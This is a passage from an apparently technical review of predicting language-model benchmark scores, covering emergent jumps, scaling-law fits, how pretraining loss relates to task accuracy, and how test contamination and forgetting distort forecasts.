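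For each task, Wu and Lo identified by eye the compute at which accuracy starts to climb, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU. They then sorted the questions by the average score of the models below that point. On the hardest questions, scores first fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. The table uses made-up accuracies to show how these two patterns can combine to produce a flat line followed by a jump.

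| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 30% | 45% | 35% | 55% |
| Hard half | 20% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| All questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% |

Scores on single MMLU questions move in the same ways in Pythia, a family of models trained on identical data in the same order. When asked what comes from cacao seeds, the models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" shares of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. When asked what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, they gave the correct option, "none of these", shares of 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18.

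For the hard questions, Wu and Lo propose the same mechanism as in the prize tasks. On one question about where heat doesn't flow, small models favoured an option that would be right without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test either explanation.

Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They grouped questions by difficulty using the same small models whose trends they then plotted, and on MMLU those models were close to guessing. When models guess, the questions on which they happen to favour the right option end up in the easy group, and that apparent advantage disappears in larger models that guess differently. For example, one question in the easiest MMLU group asks roughly what percentage of Americans supported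 the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the scores of the other half would be a better test.

Sorting is probably not the whole explanation, because the same procedure produced no such curves on ARC or HellaSwag. The shape of the curves also depends on the choice of score. When Wu and Lo used the answer probability instead of the answer share, the falling stretches disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked.

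They turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Using only models below the jump, divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit the easy group's score against the logarithm of compute with a polynomial of degree 5, and the hard group's with one of degree 2.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

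On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models did not. On the arithmetic task, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo plot these results but don't give forecast errors, so it is hard to say how accurate the method is.

A more serious weakness is that Wu and Lo chose the cut-off after seeing where accuracy jumped. A developer making a real forecast would not know how close their largest model was to the jump. When Wu and Lo lowered the MMLU cut-off to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the degree-5 curve no longer captured the trend, though a degree-3 curve did. On a Persian question-answering task, the degree-3 curve was too flat and the degree-5 curve worked. Some of the method's success also comes from the shape of the curves. A parabola that has dipped and turned upwards keeps getting steeper, so it will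 predict a steep climb whether or not one is coming.

### Tasks with many steps

A jump can also appear when everything the model does improves gradually. One explanation, which *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) describes, is that a task may have several key steps and the model fails until it can handle all of them. If a task has n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer, then

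probability of a correct answer = p^n

For ten steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase half as large, adds 49 points. On a plot with only a few model sizes, the second gain looks like a sudden new ability.

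Forecasting the final score is much easier for someone who can grade the separate steps, because the success rate per step is well above zero long before the final score is. Small errors in the predicted rate per step still become larger errors in the final score. If a task requires ten independent steps to succeed, predicting 0.94 per step when the true rate is 0.95 gives a forecast of 54% instead of 60%.

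The formula also assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose a model gets every step right in half the problems but only 60% of the steps right in the other half. Its average success rate per step is 80%, yet it solves about 50% of the problems instead of the 11% the formula predicts. A mix of easy and hard problems therefore makes scores rise earlier and more gradually, so the multi-step account predicts a sharp jump only on tasks whose problems are similar in difficulty.

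### Results that fall into two groups

The multi-step account attributes success to how reliable a model of a given size is. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that two models of the same size can differ completely because only one has learned a skill.

One study trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the fraction of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. A developer who trains one model per size is likely to see something close to the most common result.

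If q is the probability that a run learns the skill, the expected score is

average score = q × (average of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (average of failed runs)

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 2% at both model sizes, but the larger model raises q, the probability that a run succeeds, from 0.3 to 0.7. The average score rises from 28% to 64%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a jump from 2% to 90%, a 9% chance of seeing a drop from 90% to 2%, and a 42% chance of seeing no change.

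Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained networks to count. As the networks got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept getting more accurate, but the average fell at first because fewer runs succeeded. In the prize tasks, a shortcut caused the U-shaped curve instead. A forecaster who trained one model per size could not tell the two causes apart.

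To avoid training many language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 base models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't give a valid answer letter. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough for every copy to score around chance or better.

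The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The pretraining loss of the same copies formed a single, smooth group. Two models can therefore have the same pretraining loss, which is what scaling laws predict, and still differ in whether they can take the test.

This experiment mostly shows how models relearn an answer format, since the original Qwen models had already learned it. It also compares only two model sizes. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run 80 times, so how often the seed determines whether a very large model has a skill is uncertain. Luck may matter less for skills that such a model has many opportunities to learn, as the results with more MMLU questions suggest.

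### A formula with a transition

An ordinary power law can't describe a flat stretch followed by a climb, or a curve that changes direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one transition, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is an error measure, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. The constant a is the lowest error that scaling can reach, b sets the height of the curve, and d is the value of x at the transition. Well below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the curve approaches a power law with exponent c₀ + c₁. The smaller the constant f, the sharper the transition.

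The curve's shape depends on the constants. If c₀ is 0 and c₁ is positive, the error stays at chance level and then falls, which gives a jump in accuracy. If c₀ is negative and c₀ + c₁ is positive, the error rises before it falls, so the accuracy curve is U-shaped. Scores on the easy questions in Wu and Lo's study changed direction twice, so fitting them would take a second transition, which adds three constants. With enough transitions the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to known results is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

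The table shows three made-up accuracy curves for a four-option test. All start at chance, can reach 100% and have f = 0.5. Curve A has its transition at 10^22 FLOP, with c₁ = 0.5. Curve B has a much steeper transition at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with c₁ = 2. Curve C is the same as A except that its transition is at 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
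| 10^21 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^23 | 76.3% | 97.1% | 25.2% |
| 10^24 | 92.5% | 100.0% | 36.9% |

At 10^21 FLOP, the three scores differ by at most 0.2 points, too little for a realistic test to detect. A and B differ by less than 0.001 points at that scale but by 21 points at 10^23 FLOP.

The formula shows why A and B look the same. When c₀ is 0 and x is far below d, it simplifies to

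y ≈ a + b × (1 − c₁f × (x/d)^(1/f))

The constants c₁ and d appear only in the combination c₁f / d^(1/f). A steeper, later transition can give the same value as a gentler, earlier one, so the early scores do not determine the transition's size and location separately. Error-free measurements could in principle distinguish the curves if the formula were exactly right, but real scores are far too noisy.

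Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit on a small task, four-digit addition, where x was the number of training examples. The transition came at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720, about 1.7 times as many. They averaged more than 1,000 seeds for each point, so a developer with one noisy run per size would probably need runs even further past the transition.

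### Signs that a transition may be coming

More detailed measurements may help before a transition, when the overall score contains little information. On a task with several steps, the developer can grade the steps separately or let the model try each problem many times. If a task has ten steps and the model's success rate is 0.50 per step, a model that tries each of 164 problems once has an 85% chance of solving none. Thousands of attempts would show that its success rate is about 1 in 1,000, and the developer could extrapolate from a rise in that rate from one model size to the next.

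A score clearly below chance suggests that the model has learned a wrong strategy. On 300 two-option questions, for example, guessing gives 50% with a standard error of 2.9 points, so a score of 40% is very unlikely to be luck. The developer can then look at which wrong answers the model favours. If they answer a simpler version of the question, as on NeQA, a larger model may learn the full version. But PaLM kept getting worse on four of the prize tasks, so a recovery may take a long time or never come.

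Training several small models with different seeds can reveal a skill at sizes where most runs still lack it. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, runs split into two groups at a smaller size than the one where the most common result jumped, so a few successful runs showed that networks of that size could already learn the task. Such a search can take a lot of compute. If 5% of runs succeed, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Finding none would not rule out a jump at a larger size, because the two groups appeared abruptly, once the networks were large enough to learn the skill at all.

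## Why models with the same loss can differ on the same task

Zhao and colleagues found that copies of one model that differed only in random seed had the same pretraining loss but differed in whether they could take the MMLU test. Models with equal loss can also differ in more systematic ways, because loss is an average over every token in a text, while a task may depend on only a few of them.

Suppose 98% of the tokens in a validation text are common words and 2% are the results of calculations. The table gives made-up losses, in nats, for two models.

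| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on common words | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Loss on arithmetic | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| Loss on all tokens | 1.984 | 1.984 |
| Typical probability of the right arithmetic token | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If an answer consists of two such tokens, model A answers correctly about 9% of the time and model B about 64%. Their average losses are identical because model B is worse at common words by only 0.02 nats, about the size of a typical error in a loss forecast.

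If the tokens that matter for a task make up a fraction w of the text, lowering the loss on them by δ is offset by a rise of wδ/(1 − w) in the loss on the other tokens. The rarer the task's tokens are, the more two models with the same average loss can differ on them. If only one token in a thousand were arithmetic, a rise of 0.001 nats on all the other tokens would offset model B's advantage.

This arithmetic shows that models with the same loss can differ greatly in skill, but not that real models do. Whether they do depends on how their training differed.

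### Models trained on the same data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which training choices change the relation between loss on general text and loss on a task. They trained models of about 400 million parameters, added published ones, and compared models that differed in one respect. For each set-up they fitted the curve

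task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses such a model can reach on the text and on the task, and K and κ set the curve's shape.

Changing the model's size, the amount of text it could process at once or the learning rate barely moved this curve. Replacing Llama with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with the earlier ones, also had little effect. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Even removing duplicates from the Pile, a corpus of mixed sources, shifted it slightly.

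The table shows four of their models after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages. The task losses are measured on the correct answers.

| Training text | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
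| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but their task losses depend mainly on the training text. The C4 models do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which are about everyday situations, and the Pile models do better on the school and academic questions of ARC Easy and MMLU. Averaging the task losses also hides these differences, since the average over these tasks and ARC Challenge is between 4.68 and 4.78 for all four models.

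Architectures do not always match this closely. A Mamba model and a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu both reached a loss of 2.90 on it, but their losses on ARC Easy were 5.27 and 5.73. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the four ARC Easy values in the table.

Loss on the correct answer also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, which account for much of the difficulty in predicting multiple-choice accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge followed the fitted curve well even though its accuracy never rose above chance. The study therefore supports a close link between pretraining loss and the probability of the correct answer when the data are fixed, but it doesn't test how that probability translates into accuracy.

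In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for models with normalisation layers before or after each block, using ARC Easy and other tasks that small models can partly solve. Models of both designs followed the same trend. The researchers call this link between loss and accuracy the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of loss).

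A possible explanation comes from comparing losses on different parts of a text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained models on identical data with six different optimisers, the rules that turn errors into parameter updates. Switching optimisers raised or lowered the loss by about the same amount everywhere. For two models A and B, the ideal form of this pattern is

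loss of A on token d − loss of B on token d = c, for every token d

If this held exactly, two models with equal average loss would have c = 0 and therefore equal loss on every token. The two models in the arithmetic example would then have to differ in more than their optimiser. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly constant difference, the five other optimisers all scored above 0.95 against Adam, the usual choice, after 2,000 training steps. Moderate changes to the architecture also preserved the pattern, but training on text from a different source could break it.

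The pattern can only be approximate, because a token's loss cannot fall by 0.5 if it is only 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement from average losses on batches of text. Each batch mixes many kinds of token, so a difference confined to rare kinds, such as those in arithmetic, could go unnoticed.

### How the validation text changes the comparison

When models have different training data, the choice of validation text can reverse which of them performs better at the same loss. Lourie and colleagues found this in 2025 when they compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. The task was CoQA, in which a model answers a series of connected questions about a passage. The RedPajama models reached a given score at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages.

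On HellaSwag, the two groups of models lay on the same curve when the validation text was C4. When it was code, the C4 models again appeared far better.

The likely reason is that RedPajama includes a good deal of code, while C4's filters removed most of it. The following made-up numbers show how that can reverse a comparison.

| Training text | Loss on C4 | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
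| C4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 20% |
| RedPajama | 2.9 | 1.4 | 22% |

The RedPajama model scores higher on CoQA than the C4 model, but which training text looks better at equal loss depends on the text used to measure loss. On C4 text, the RedPajama model has the higher loss and still scores higher, so RedPajama looks better. On code, the C4 model has a far higher loss but scores almost as well, so C4 looks better. A developer choosing between training texts should therefore compare task results at equal compute.

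Two studies can find different curves for the same task even when the training text and the text used to measure loss are the same. The CommonsenseQA curve differed between the collection from Gadre and colleagues and the one from DataDecide, although both include models trained on C4 and Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of both on C4. The two studies used different numbers of answer options and different worked examples. Gadre and colleagues varied the number of worked examples from task to task, while DataDecide always gave five selected ones.

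The architectures also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But architecture had little effect in the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, so the test format is a more likely explanation. A developer who uses a published loss-to-score curve would therefore need to match the test format as well as the training data.

### Whether equal loss and equal data are enough

An earlier study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict the idea that equal loss and equal data lead to equal skill. The researchers trained masked language models, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196, and train models until their loss was close to it. The tasks in the table are to identify the grammatical category at a particular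 place in a sentence's structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm task performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst task scores. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of generated text. Scores kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

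Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest loss. On a third task, the ordinary model was more than twice as flat as the deliberately harmed one and scored 5.5 points higher.

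The way the researchers tested the models explains most of the conflict. They trained a new classifier on each model's internal values, sometimes adjusting the model as well, whereas base-model benchmarks usually use the output probabilities. Two models that give the same probability to every continuation of every prompt must choose the same answers on a multiple-choice test, even if their internal values differ. The lookup table is the clearest example of how internal values can differ in this way, because its outputs are exactly right but its internal values contain nothing beyond those outputs that a classifier could use.

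Their models were also much closer to the lowest possible loss than models trained on real text are. Liu and colleagues say that reaching that minimum on real text is currently too expensive. The results are therefore weak evidence against using loss to predict a base model's score. They are more relevant to fine-tuning, where a larger model may improve more than a smaller one that starts with the same loss.

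*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) supports that concern with real language models. It compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on downstream tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tried only two weight decay values and saw no effect on their curves.

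A newer result is harder to reconcile with the idea that data and loss determine a model's skills. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a training corpus as a set of sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Each source has its own best parameter values, and ordinary training finds a compromise that may be far from all of them. The paper's optimiser takes small steps on one source after another, then passes the combined parameter change to an ordinary optimiser. This favours parameter values where training on any of the sources would change the model in similar ways.

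In a simplified model where every loss is a quadratic curve, they derive

expected loss on a new task = C + aσ²/K

C is the training loss, a is the steepness of the curves, and σ² measures the spread between the best parameter values for different tasks. Two models with the same C can therefore differ on a new task if one has a smaller σ². The derivation assumes that the new task resembles the training sources the way they resemble one another.

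With a 3-billion-parameter model, the new optimiser reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the usual one but raised accuracy by 15% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and 4% on HumanEval. Loss on text from outside the training mixture was 0.012 lower. The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain until other groups repeat the experiment, because GSM8K scores were too noisy to separate good recipes from bad ones in the 1-billion-parameter models that Heineman and colleagues tested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only common optimiser settings and left open the possibility that a new method might behave differently. It would be risky to fit a curve to runs with one optimiser and use it to forecast a run with another that was designed to break the usual link between loss and task accuracy.

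### When even task loss is misleading

Measuring loss on text from the task itself does not always avoid the problem, as Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found for translation in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on text in one or two languages, then took copies from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on example translations. They measured each fine-tuned copy's loss on translations and its BLEU score, which counts how many short word sequences in the model's translation also appear in a reference translation.

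With pretraining text split equally between the two languages, both measures improved steadily. BLEU followed the formula

BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the amount of pretraining text, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Four early measurements were enough to predict the later ones well.

For English-to-French translation, the formula did not fit when the pretraining text was only English and the fine-tuning set was small. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, BLEU fluctuated or fell, although the loss on translations kept improving along a power law. The same happened when the pretraining text was only German or only Romanian, but not when it was only French.

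This loss is measured on translations after fine-tuning, so averaging over irrelevant text doesn't explain the failure. One possible cause is that the loss measures how well the model predicts each word when the preceding words are correct, whereas BLEU scores a translation that the model writes alone, where an early mistake can spoil what follows. Isik and colleagues ruled out overly short translations as the cause but didn't find the actual cause.

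They attribute the irregular scores to poorly matched pretraining data and propose a measure of the match:

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7 × P_s + 0.8 × P_t

P_s and P_t are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. Equal shares give an alignment of 1, English alone gives 0.7, and text in neither language gives 0. But English-to-German scores stayed regular after pretraining on only French or only Romanian, where the alignment is 0. Scores can therefore be irregular when the match is poor, but alignment doesn't predict when they will be.

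### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

In the arithmetic example, counting only the arithmetic tokens would separate the two models at once, with losses of 1.20 and 0.22. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, developed a way to learn such weights automatically. They replace the average loss with a weighted one:

capability score = −(1/N) × the sum of wᵢ × ln pᵢ over all tokens

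Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, wᵢ is that token's weight for a particular benchmark, and N is the number of characters in the text. An S-shaped curve then converts the score into accuracy.

A small language model with an added scoring layer assigns the weights. Ge and colleagues take the token losses and benchmark scores of existing models, then alternate between fitting the S-shaped curve and adjusting the scoring layer to reduce the remaining error. For BIG-Bench Hard, this gave large weights to tokens that take some reasoning to predict. They used only 550 passages of text, drawn from the benchmarks.

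They fitted the method to the smaller models in several openly released families and used it to predict the scores of larger models. The table converts the predictions' mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
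| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The weights helped greatly on every benchmark tested except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. The task in HellaSwag is to pick the likely continuation of ordinary text, so perhaps most tokens are relevant to it. Loss on the correct answers did worst, although it tracks scores well among models trained with the same recipe. Ge and colleagues think differences in training data distort this loss when the models come from different families.

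The test was easier than a real forecast because Ge and colleagues used the large models' measured token losses, which a developer would have to predict before the run, and because the fit included smaller models from the families they tested, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. In a separate experiment, they trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions and predicted the models' scores accurately, but the fit included early checkpoints from both series. The method has therefore not yet been used to predict scores for a data mixture with no results in the fit.

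### Changing the mixture between the small and large runs

A loss-to-score curve is specific to the data mixture of the runs used to fit it. If a developer fits the curve to small runs and then improves the mixture for the large run, the score forecast can be wrong even when the loss forecast is exact.

Part of the error comes from measuring loss on the mixture itself. Suppose the developer raises arithmetic's share of the mixture from 2% to 10%. On text with the new proportions, model A's loss is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.92, down from 1.984, even though the model hasn't changed. If it started at the midpoint of the steep illustrative curve from earlier, that drop of 0.064 would raise its predicted accuracy from 62.5% to 84%.

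Keeping the validation text fixed removes this error, but the curve still moves because models learn different skills from the new mixture. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a developer who had trained on the Pile would expect a loss of about 4.5 on MMLU answers at a FineWeb-Edu loss of 3.3. At the same FineWeb-Edu loss, models trained on C4 had MMLU losses of 5.0 and 5.3.

The relationship between loss and task performance can also change within a single training run, because developers often finish pretraining on a different data mixture. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages. In the first stage, benchmark scores rose as the loss fell. In the second, the developers tried three configurations, and each successive one reached a lower training loss but did worse on the benchmarks. They suspect a mismatch between the second-stage data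 and the tasks.

Heineman and colleagues used small models to rank 25 training texts and often got the order right, though they compared the likelihood of task answers instead of pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about rankings when they conclude in their 2026 study that small experiments can compare model designs but are of limited use for choosing data, because loss no longer reliably predicts skill when the data changes. Predicting an actual score is harder than ranking, and the safest way to do it after a change of mixture is to train new small models on the new mixture. Ge and colleagues point out that repeating this for every candidate mixture takes much more compute.

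## Test questions in the training data, and why their effect grows with scale

Training data can also contain test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. Benchmark questions appear on web pages, in code repositories and in collections of exercises, and a corpus of trillions of tokens probably includes some of them. A model that remembers an answer scores a point without needing the skill being tested. This effect usually changes with scale, which distorts the curve that a developer extrapolates. Forecasts would suffer little if contamination raised every model's score by the same amount.

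### What counts as contamination

Suppose a test includes the question "A shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pencils. How many pencils does it sell?" The table shows four kinds of training text that could help a model answer it.

| Training text | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, word for word, followed by "96" |
| Paraphrase | "A dozen packs hold eight pencils each. How many pencils are there?", followed by "96" |
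| Leaked answer | A marking key for the test that gives 96 for this question |
| Practice | "A farm fills 15 crates with 6 melons each. How many melons is that?" |

Exact copies, paraphrases and leaked answers all count as contamination, because a model can use them to answer this question without learning to multiply. The melon problem is ordinary practice, since a model that learns from it will also do better on new questions.

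Exact copies of test questions are the easiest to find in training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, notes that a search for matching text misses paraphrases, and that questions can also reach a model through other datasets built from the benchmark. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which masked or noisy copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean examples from the same field.

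### How a growing effect misleads a forecast

Let a be a model's clean accuracy, the fraction of questions it would get right without any leaks. If a fraction q of the questions leaked and the model recalls the answers to a fraction r of those, then

observed accuracy = a + q × r × (1 − a)

The formula includes the factor 1 − a because recalling an answer only helps on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The table applies the formula to three made-up models, with training compute increasing by the same factor from each model to the next.

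| Model | Clean accuracy | Questions leaked | Leaked answers recalled | Points added | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 20% | 10% | 1.2 | 41.2% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 40% | 4.0 | 54.0% |
| Large | 60% | 20% | 80% | 6.4 | 66.4% |

The observed scores lie almost exactly on a straight line, and extending it gives a forecast of about 79% for the next model. That model's clean accuracy would be 70%, so the forecast overstates its skill by 9 points. The forecast is also too high for the contaminated score, which would be only 76% even if the model recalled every leaked answer. The developer could not detect either error from the three observed scores.

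The forecast goes wrong because recall rises with scale. If all the models recalled 40% of the leaked answers, their scores would be 44.8, 54.0 and 63.2%. The line would forecast 72.4%, which is what the next model would score and only 2.4 points above its clean accuracy. If recall fell from 80% to 40% to 10%, the forecast would be 66%, which is 4 points below the next model's clean accuracy. Developers therefore need to know how recall changes with scale as well as how much of the test has leaked.

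### Why recall and leaks change with scale

Larger training runs use more text, so they include more leaked test questions. Suppose copies of a test question turn up at random, on average once per trillion tokens. A run on 20 billion tokens then has a 2% chance of including the question, a run on 200 billion has an 18% chance, and a run on 2 trillion has an 86% chance. If a developer's small runs use samples of the final corpus, they will therefore contain fewer leaks than the large run.

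Larger models also tend to remember more from each copy of a test question. But training on more text can make a model forget copies it saw early on, because later updates change the same parameters. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch on educational web pages. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points, some 4 times and others 12 or 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data. Before the experiment they removed near-duplicate questions, so that a model couldn't learn answers to questions in one group from those in another.

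The table shows their results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The recall columns apply the formula above to these scores.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies | Recall, 4 copies | Recall, 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% | 20% | 46% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 31% | 63% |
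| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% | 32% | 63% |

With 4 copies, recall tripled between the smallest model and the 774-million-parameter one, then levelled off. It rose more gently than in the worked example, although compute grew about 170-fold across the table. With 144 copies, every model recalled at least 90% of the answers. Larger models could answer more of the questions anyway, so the gain from contamination shrank with size, from 54 points to 43.

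These experiments probably understate how fast the effect of contamination grows in practice. Bordt and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed while the amount of training text grew 13-fold. If the smallest and largest models had been trained on random samples of the same corpus, and the smallest had seen 4 copies, the largest would have seen about 52. According to the table, the largest model's gain would then be between 30 and 43 points, compared with 6 for the smallest.

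In preliminary runs, a single copy changed accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

### How models forget test questions

When Bordt and colleagues kept the model at 124 million parameters and trained it for longer, the effect of contamination faded. With 12 copies of each question spread through training, the model did clearly better on seen questions than on unseen ones at 40 tokens per parameter, but not significantly better at 300. In another test, they inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with fresh text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, some of the advantage remained.

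They found similar forgetting in a larger model. When they trained a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B on four benchmarks, four times each, its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. OLMo-1B forgot at the same rate after adjusting for model size, so a model with six times the parameters needed about six times as much new text to forget as much.

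Weight decay may account for part of this. In the common optimiser AdamW, each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. After T further steps, the fraction of an earlier update that remains is

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, w falls to 5% after 100,000 steps. In the experiments with the 124-million-parameter model, the effect of contamination always faded faster than w, so Bordt and colleagues used w to estimate forgetting in models too large to retrain. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume a value for Llama's weight decay. Their estimate is also no evidence that Llama forgot test questions that leaked into the other 90% of its data.

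Accidental leaks are also usually scattered through a corpus rather than concentrated at its beginning. The models best retained the questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. A leak in the final stage of training leaves little time for forgetting.

### Whether larger models gain more

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted translation tests into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first removed the test examples that already overlapped with this data, about 10% of the total. For each size they trained an uncontaminated model, then branched off copies and varied what test material they inserted, when and how often.

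When complete pairs of source text and translation leaked into the training data, the 1-billion-parameter model gained up to about 9 BLEU points and the 8-billion-parameter model up to 30, with the larger model gaining 2.5 times as much on average. Leaking only the source text or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers also tested the models on examples from the following year, which they had not inserted into the training data. Gains from complete pairs were up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the new one, so most of the improvement on the leaked test came from memory.

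The 2.5-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Both models trained on the same 325 billion tokens, which is 325 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 41 for the larger. The smaller model therefore had far more opportunity to forget relative to its size. Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably too many tokens for the smaller model, but they wanted both models to see the same data. They also used only one seed.

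Their results on timing agree with those of Bordt and colleagues. In one case, an early leak caused a spike of about 70 BLEU points that shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Spreading the copies evenly through training caused the largest lasting gain. The gains also depended on the model having some knowledge of the language. In three languages that the researchers had left out of the training mixture, even 100 copies of the test had almost no effect.

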